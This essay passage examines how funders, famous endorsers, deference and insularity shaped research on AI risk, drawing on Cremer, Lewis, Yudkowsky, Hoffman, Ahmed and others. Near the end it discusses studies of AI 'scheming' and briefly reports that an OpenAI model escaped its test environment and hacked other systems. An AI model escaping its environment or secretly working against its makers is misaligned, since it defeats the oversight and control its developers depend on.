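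Her account is direct evidence that some researchers were afraid, but not that a funder punished anyone, and she did not say that one had. Some readers may also have opposed publication because they thought the paper was weak. Without names or comments, an outsider can't tell whether an opponent disliked the argument or worried about a grant. The fear alone could still have done harm, because a researcher who wrongly expects to lose a job over criticism will stay as quiet as one who is right.

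Defenders of the funders could reply that the funders had also paid for criticism. Both authors had worked at institutes that relied on donors from this circle, and Kemp kept working at CSER afterwards. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest offering $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI, though it collapsed before it could pay. Open Philanthropy helped to fund a tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at only about 0.4%, compared with 3% among specialists. A funder that wanted only agreement would not have paid for those forecasts, whether or not they were right.

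These examples show only that funders tolerated some disagreement. When a funder offers a prize for changing its mind, the funder is still the judge. Funders can also welcome a lower estimate of the danger more easily than the argument that a few rich people should not be choosing the research questions. Cremer and Kemp made the second kind of criticism, which threatened the funders' authority as well as their conclusions.

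Another defence of taking the money is that researchers had no other source of it. Academic funders had shown little interest in AI risk before 2015, and a donor who withdrew to keep the field independent might have ended it. This was a good defence in 2010, but it became weaker as the field grew, because Open Philanthropy could by then have paid other bodies to award grants on its behalf or given institutes endowments that it could not withdraw.

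Cremer's post recommended that the movement rely less on technology billionaires, break up its large funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical work. The collapse of FTX eleven months later bore out her warning about depending on very rich donors, but it is not evidence of why people had objected to the paper.

### What medicine and tobacco research suggest

Other fields have measured funders' influence much better. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies that compared drug and device research sponsored by manufacturers with other research. Sponsored studies were about 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They were no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality, so the sponsors seem to have got better results in less obvious ways, which may include testing a drug against a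 weak rival or leaving disappointing results unpublished.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a stronger effect in a 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. These reviews are a closer parallel to AI risk than drug trials are, because reviewers weigh evidence that others have collected, which leaves more room for judgement.

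The comparison is limited because a tobacco company loses sales if passive smoking is harmful, whereas Open Philanthropy sells nothing and would save money if AI turned out to be safe. Its staff have beliefs and reputations to protect, and some of its donors have owned shares in AI companies, but these interests conflict. An investor might want people to think AI products are safe, while a grant-maker who has spent ten years on the danger might be reluctant to accept that there is none.

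The method also works badly for research on AI risk. Lundh's team could compare thousands of trials with and without a sponsor, but hardly anyone published on AI extinction without support from the same few donors, so there is no good comparison group. Open Philanthropy funds people who are worried about AI because they are the ones who want to study it, and their worry usually came before the grant. If funded researchers gave higher estimates of the danger than unfunded ones, that would not show that the money had changed anyone's mind.

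Funders influenced which questions researchers studied, since that was the purpose of their grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed the overlapping roles, and Tallinn spoke openly about his investments. FTX's collapse cost researchers money. Cremer's account makes it likely that some people held back criticism, but nobody has shown how many did, or that a funder ever withdrew a grant because of criticism. An anonymous survey of grantees and rejected applicants, run by someone other than their funders, could begin to answer these questions.

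## Reliance on eminent names and the freedom to disagree

The advocates needed the approval of professors as well as donors. To get a professor's signature, an advocate has to write a statement the professor will accept. A newcomer who joins because eminent people are worried may never learn why they are worried. Ignoring eminent opinion is also risky, because a group that listens only to its own members shuts out the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

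### What people said and what they signed

A weak claim attracts more signatures than a strong one, but outsiders can infer less from each signature about what the signer believes. Suppose half of 100 researchers are worried that AI could kill everyone. A mild letter signed by 90% of the worried researchers and 80% of the others would carry 85 names, but only 45 would belong to worried people. A blunt letter signed by 30% of the worried and 2% of the others would look far less impressive in a newspaper, with only 16 names, but 15 of them would belong to worried people.

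FLI's letter of January 2015 was mild and did not mention extinction. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Jaan Tallinn both signed it, although their own views were more alarming. Legg had told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and Tallinn had put the danger in double digits. Bart Selman, who thought superintelligence was not much of a worry, also signed the letter, and it matched his opinion much better than theirs.

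None of them was dishonest, since agreeing with a weak claim does not mean denying a stronger one. Legg had also given his estimate publicly, in an interview on a specialist website. But few of the people who read about the letter would have seen the interview, so most could not tell how much the signers disagreed.

FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause had the opposite problem, because it was more drastic than some signers' own views. Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signers why they had signed. Many were mainly worried about companies racing one another, and few expected a pause to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign and explained in *Time* that month that he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, so readers learned more about his opinion than they would have from his signature.

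Co-authors make similar compromises. Katja Grace's paper on the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers presented their forecasts as important evidence about when advanced AI would arrive. Grace said elsewhere that people should give experts' forecasts much less weight. Her co-authors may have disagreed with her, but the paper's readers would not have learned of her doubts.

The 2015 letter's modest wording has a good defence. Its main claim, that making AI reliable deserved more research, was true, and people who disagreed about superintelligence could act on it together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision, and they would decide very little if they had to settle the theory first. Similarly, Thomas Dietterich and MIRI did not have to agree about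 extinction before each took a grant to make machines safer.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls "AI safety" a "boundary object", meaning something that different communities can work on together while each understands it in its own way. A 2022 White House document used "safety" to cover discrimination and bias, while the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used it mainly for mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. Wang thinks the loose meaning makes cooperation possible but warns that it can conceal a political choice. For instance, American limits on chip exports to China can pass as a safety measure even if the rivalry behind them makes a catastrophe more likely.

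Modest wording therefore works well for starting a research programme, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of what experts believe. This causes problems when people treat them as good evidence, as journalists did in 2015.

Advocates may also have overestimated how much bluntness would hurt them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had argued that summer that people who worked on AI policy should say what they feared, and that listeners responded better to concern stated without embarrassment. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed the book as a clear and compelling account of the risks, but did not say that he agreed with the title. Yudkowsky and Soares could be blunt and still get a famous endorser, partly because Bernanke worded his endorsement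 carefully. The subject was also far more respectable by then than in 2015, so the book does not show that a blunt letter would have succeeded in 2015.

### When to trust one's own analysis

People who encountered AI risk before it was a respectable subject had to decide whether to believe an argument that most experts ignored. In late 2017, two writers gave opposite advice about such decisions. In his short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky defended trusting one's own analysis in some conditions. Gregory Lewis, a British doctor active in effective altruism, argued in his essay "In defence of epistemic modesty" for deferring to experts.

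Yudkowsky argues that an amateur should not expect to know better than the stock market whether a large company's shares are too cheap, because thousands of skilled people would make money by correcting the price. Many other institutions, he argues, have no such mechanism. Decision-makers may gain nothing from being right, those who know better may be unable to prove it to those who could act, or everyone may be stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can leave unless others do too. Expert opinion in such a field can stay wrong for years, and an outsider who checks both the incentives and the evidence can sometimes do better.

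One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with some economists that its monetary policy was much too tight. The bank's governors were far better qualified than he was, but they did not get richer if Japan's economy grew. The bank loosened its policy in 2013 and growth improved, which he took as support for his view. He had judged that one group of economists was more believable than the officials in charge, which is easier than working out a new theory of money.

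The weak point is the step from "the experts may be wrong" to "I am right". Poor incentives are a reason to trust experts less, but not to trust a particular critic more. The critic may have poor incentives too, as an amateur economist is not paid for accuracy either. A critic can also easily think of a reason why almost any profession might be mistaken. Yudkowsky knew this and advised readers to make many predictions and check the results. But his book describes a few successes without providing a full record of his attempts, so readers cannot work out how often the method fails.

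Lewis's argument has three main premises:

- A person's opinion is like a reading from an imperfect instrument.
- An opinion is not more accurate because it happens to be one's own. A stranger watching two equally well-informed people disagree would have no reason to favour either.
- Experts have usually already considered the arguments that convince an amateur, so an amateur who learns what the experts think and then adds those arguments again is counting them twice.

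He concluded that people should generally adopt the experts' view, even when their own analysis leads them to disagree. He still wanted them to analyse questions themselves, but to keep two opinions apart, one based on their own reasoning and one that also takes everybody else's into account, and to act on the second.

The arithmetic of averaging supports him, within limits. If n people each make an estimate with a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the typical error of their average is:

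s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If twenty people each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is off by only about 2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is off by about 7, and adding a million more people would hardly improve it. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same papers are likely to share some of their mistakes, which is a version of Goldman's point about copied opinions. Even so, their average is no worse than the estimate of one expert chosen at random.

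Lewis's third premise is harder to apply to AI risk. In 2005 most AI researchers had never considered the advocates' arguments, let alone rejected them. A modest person also has to decide who the experts are, and that choice can settle the question in advance. Machine-learning researchers knew how the systems worked, but few had studied whether such systems might escape human control, and most of the people who had studied it were already worried.

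Deferring to the profession would also have led to very different conclusions at different times. In 2009 it would have meant sharing the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism". By 2023 it would have meant adopting the surveyed researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, which many people would consider high enough to justify an enormous effort. Some of the change came from new evidence that everyone could see, but the early arguments existed because a few people had been immodest enough to pursue them. Lewis could reply that they might have done the same work while believing the conclusion less firmly. That is possible in principle, but it is hard to imagine Yudkowsky spending twenty years on an idea he thought was probably wrong.

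Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to. Both would tell an amateur not to second-guess share prices, and both accept that some bodies of experts are unreliable. They disagree about whether an individual can identify those bodies well enough to act on that judgement. Lewis's advice is safer for an outsider with no record of successful predictions, while Yudkowsky's is more useful for a field that needs somebody to examine neglected ideas, provided that most of the people who follow it expect to fail.

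Yudkowsky also thought that people ignored AI risk because they were afraid of looking silly. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people who had been told to ignore it. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and that there would never be such a signal for AI.

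Famous endorsers gave people something like that permission in 2014. But the experiment does not show that permission leads people to the truth. Other people's calm is weak but reasonable evidence that there is no fire, and an alarm can go off by mistake.

People who join AI safety research need to understand the argument, unlike people responding to a fire alarm, who can leave without understanding fires. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who find the explanations confusing but still believe the conclusions. It warns that wrong arguments lead to useless solutions, though it allows that some people might do useful work without being able to defend the case for it.

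Experienced researchers seem to disagree more than newcomers might suppose. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. He had asked them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, which may be why the disagreements came out. When he asked about the field's mistakes, some said that it was too insular and that its members did not think independently enough. Seventeen people are too few to show how common these opinions are.

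### Trust as a reason for more trust

Deference becomes circular when a group treats other people's trust as evidence that it deserves trust. In April 2017 Ben Hoffman accused effective altruism of this in *Effective altruism is self-recommending*. He compared the movement to a three-year-old who has learned to earn stickers for good behaviour and one morning proudly covers the whole chart herself.

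Hoffman's main example was GiveWell, which had built its reputation on evidence. It estimated in advance how much good a charity would do, but measured its own success largely by how much money people gave on its advice. That figure measured donors' trust in GiveWell, not how many lives the money saved. The same trust then helped its leaders found Open Philanthropy, which backed projects whose results were harder to check, including work on AI. In early 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, launched four funds for donors who wanted someone else to choose for them, all managed by staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Hoffman argued that at each step people trusted the next project because they had confidence in the last one, although nobody had checked whether the last one had worked.

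He also described what happened to VillageReach, a charity that improved the supply of vaccines in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that the charity could save a life for less than $1,000, and donors gave it more than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell later came to doubt the evidence. But on its page about the charity, it said it had withdrawn the recommendation because VillageReach lacked room for more funding, and it kept counting the donations as part of its own impact.

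Some of the replies under the essay weaken the charge. One reader found a March 2012 blog post in which GiveWell admitted that a second look at VillageReach had raised "significant questions". Hoffman accepted that people who followed the blog could have noticed, though he still thought the charity's own page should have mentioned it. He also withdrew a claim about an email from 80,000 Hours after the person who wrote its newsletter corrected him.

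Hoffman took Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board as a sign that the funder now assumed its own judgement was superior. Other readers defended the seat. One pointed out that a person can want a seat without claiming to know better than the managers, because a different opinion can improve a discussion even if it is often wrong. Hoffman called this a decent alternative explanation, and added that the more irrational the funder thought OpenAI's managers were, the more it would have to rely on control.

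Another reader predicted that the four funds would correct themselves, because donors would leave if the managers reported poor results. A year later someone checked and found only lists of grants and amounts. A year is too short to judge most research, but the managers could at least have said what they expected each grant to achieve and by when.

In another exchange, one commenter preferred fund managers from within the movement, because its members trusted one another and shared the right values. Someone replied that this could make them easy to exploit for a person who used the right words for bad purposes. The exchange looks more important now because, five years later, Sam Bankman-Fried, who spoke the movement's language fluently, promised its projects a fortune.

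Open Philanthropy spoke publicly about how it worked. At an event in New York a month after Hoffman's essay, Holden Karnofsky said that ambitious giving could mean relying on a "network of trusted people" and acting on ideas that one could not quickly justify to others.

Open Philanthropy (2017) published the transcript, in which he called this in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's approach but said it still required self-criticism. His candour counts against the suspicion of a confidence trick. His account also confirms much of Hoffman's description, since outsiders who cannot follow the reasons have little except the network's reputation to judge by.

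The problem is worse for AI risk than for vaccines. GiveWell could in principle count deaths in Mozambique, but nobody can measure whether a grant prevented extinction. A funder can still check smaller things, such as whether its forecasts came true and whether researchers outside its circle use the work it paid for.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, applied similar reasoning to forecasts in a July 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". She began with an organisation that said human-level AI was probably less than twenty years away and that many of its reasons had to stay secret, because revealing them would help people build it sooner. Her colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it. Taylor argued that people who predict imminent breakthroughs attract money, and cited earlier examples, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. Sceptics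 risked their standing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the grand claims of AI in the 1960s, recalled that MIT colleagues who worked on AI dared not be seen having lunch with him.

Scott Alexander made three objections in the comments. He thought "scam" was an unfair word for honest people whose reasoning might be biased without their knowing it. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who expected AI soon worked for non-profits, and that many of those Taylor criticised were AI professors. He also complained that she had listed the pressures on only one side. A critic could explain away support for the Democratic Party by pointing to family loyalty and advertising, but both influence Republicans too.

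The last objection is the most damaging. An AI professor in 2019 could lose respect by predicting human-level AI too early, just as Dreyfus had lost respect by doubting AI. Pointing to one of these pressures does not show which way the forecasts are wrong unless somebody measures both. AI has also advanced much faster since then than most sceptics expected, which counts heavily against the idea that forecasts of human-level AI arriving soon were mainly a way to raise money. Taylor's complaint about secrecy still holds, because even if a forecast comes true, outsiders may have had no way to assess it when they had to decide whether to pay for it.

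### The costs of a closed circle

People who stop seeking approval from eminent figures may start seeking it from one another. In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", which describes how people in the field come to share beliefs. They call the field an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), they examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

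The study uses an imagined student to explain how these activities support one another. She joins a university club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums on the same subject and takes their career advice. She gets a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers she found through the forums. Nobody forces her to believe anything, but the same community has supplied her reading, her friends, her career plan and her standard of good research, so she has few chances to meet a well-informed person who thinks it is all a mistake.

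This is a plausible account of how a view could spread without much testing, but the student is invented, and the study does not measure how many people follow her path or how many leave. Most scientific fields also train their own recruits and judge their own papers. But an experiment in physics can show that the whole profession was wrong, while a claim about superintelligence may go untested for decades. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to propose a code of conduct for the field. It notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and its code would require researchers to share their materials and document their claims so that strangers could check them.

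AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased hiring software, had the most reason to challenge the advocates. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classified each author by the keywords in the author's papers and mapped who had written with whom.

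They report that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. They also traced links through shared co-authors and found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected within five steps, modestly below the 21.5% they got when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

Their finding that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration would exist in any network of this shape, whatever its members studied. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers do not belong neatly to either.

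We can also learn little from the study about the circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It leaves out forum posts and online-only papers, where much of that circle publishes, and its "safety" category includes ordinary work on making systems robust. It shows that two groups of conference authors seldom write together, but they may still read each other's work, and other research suggests that they have much to discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about what future systems might do, but both worried about poor transparency, irreproducible research and weak governance.

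Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* considers what safety researchers lost by building their own institutions outside universities. They had good reasons to leave. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, recalls that most academics regarded their concerns as "very fringe". Universities could not afford the computers that the largest models need, and conferences were slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

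This meant that strangers scrutinised the work less. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at the main machine-learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Researchers who study language software complain that newcomers studying what happens inside AI models keep rediscovering methods published years ago. According to *Transformer*, close friendships and romances between researchers, funders and AI company staff are also common, so the people best placed to criticise a project may have personal reasons to be gentle.

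The article gives one case in which insularity may have distorted results. A group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its makers, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who badly wanted chimpanzees to talk read too much into a few striking signs. The group took scheming seriously but pointed out that a small, overlapping set of worried authors had written most of the papers on it. Their warning was about weak evidence, so better evidence can answer it. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. It took no sympathetic observer to see what the model had done, although an escape does not prove a long-term secret plan.

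Universities would not have solved everything. Peer review in computer science is slow and often careless, and some reviewers now use a chatbot to do it. Much safety research has moved to AI companies, which have problems too. A former OpenAI researcher told *Transformer* that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. *Transformer* gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the community it criticises, and discloses this in the article.

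Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, reject much more than the field's habits. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" appeared in the same journal issue as Ahmed's study. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR presents the paper as an explanation of how general AI became such a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters also hoped to perfect humanity. They argue that the same ideas, and some of the same billionaires, are behind both the companies racing to build general AI and the institutes warning about it.

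The early ties between the Extropians, the Singularity Institute and DeepMind's investors support part of this. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on history. They argue that engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but nobody can write a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres would therefore prefer that people build systems with narrow, well-defined tasks. Karnofsky had recommended something similar in 2012 for quite different reasons.

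Critics reply that the bundle joins people who want opposite things. It includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Torres answers that both believe superintelligence will decide humanity's future, and differ mainly on whether it will go well. That is true, but the difference is very large for anyone writing a law. When an earlier version of the argument circulated in 2023, James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh complained that it read like a conspiracy theory and left out transhumanism's many left-wing supporters.

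The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. The critique is more useful for explaining why a small and unusual group noticed this question first, and which other questions the group may have overlooked.

### Ways to gain standing and keep disagreeing

Several practices might let a group win respected supporters without giving up its own judgement. Hardly anyone has tested them on AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments on easier questions.

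The easiest remedy is for people to write down their own opinion before they hear anyone else's, which is close to Lewis's advice to keep two opinions apart. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as how many crimes Switzerland had recorded in a year. Students who saw one another's guesses gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. An organisation that polls its staff privately before a famous adviser speaks would avoid some of this influence.

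Publishing disagreements helps outsiders see that people within a field hold different views. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, who shared many of his concerns, replied within weeks with a list of points on which he thought Yudkowsky was wrong. Visible dissent also makes it easier for others to speak. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had given it. When one other person answered correctly, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

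Open argument does not always produce agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. The exercise did help each side identify what it disagreed about, including how quickly AI would change the world. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend similar "structured disagreement" between safety and ethics researchers, but have not tried it.

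Some funders have paid their critics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its thinking about AI. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 first prizes for disputing a popular argument that AI's abilities will suddenly improve faster than its good behaviour. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that an AI is less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the forecasting tournament whose best forecasters had put the risk of extinction far lower than the funder itself did.

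These were real critics with serious objections, but Sanders, who had entered the contest, complained that about five of the six winning essays dealt with the danger of AI, and that the judges seemed less interested in whether transformative AI would arrive by 2043. No one has published a measurement of how far the essays changed the funder's grants. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups came up with better ideas when a member truly disagreed than when someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Money is therefore probably better spent on people who already think the funder is wrong than on staff who take turns objecting.

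Endorsers can also give their reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) explained why he took AI risk more seriously than he had when he criticised the Singularity Institute. Readers could check his reasons, which they could not do with Thiel's donations. Having to give reasons can also improve an endorser's thinking, but only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify a decision to an audience whose opinion they don't know. When they do know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it. So an adviser who explains an endorsement to strangers is more likely to find its weak points than a grantee who explains the same view to a funder who already holds it.
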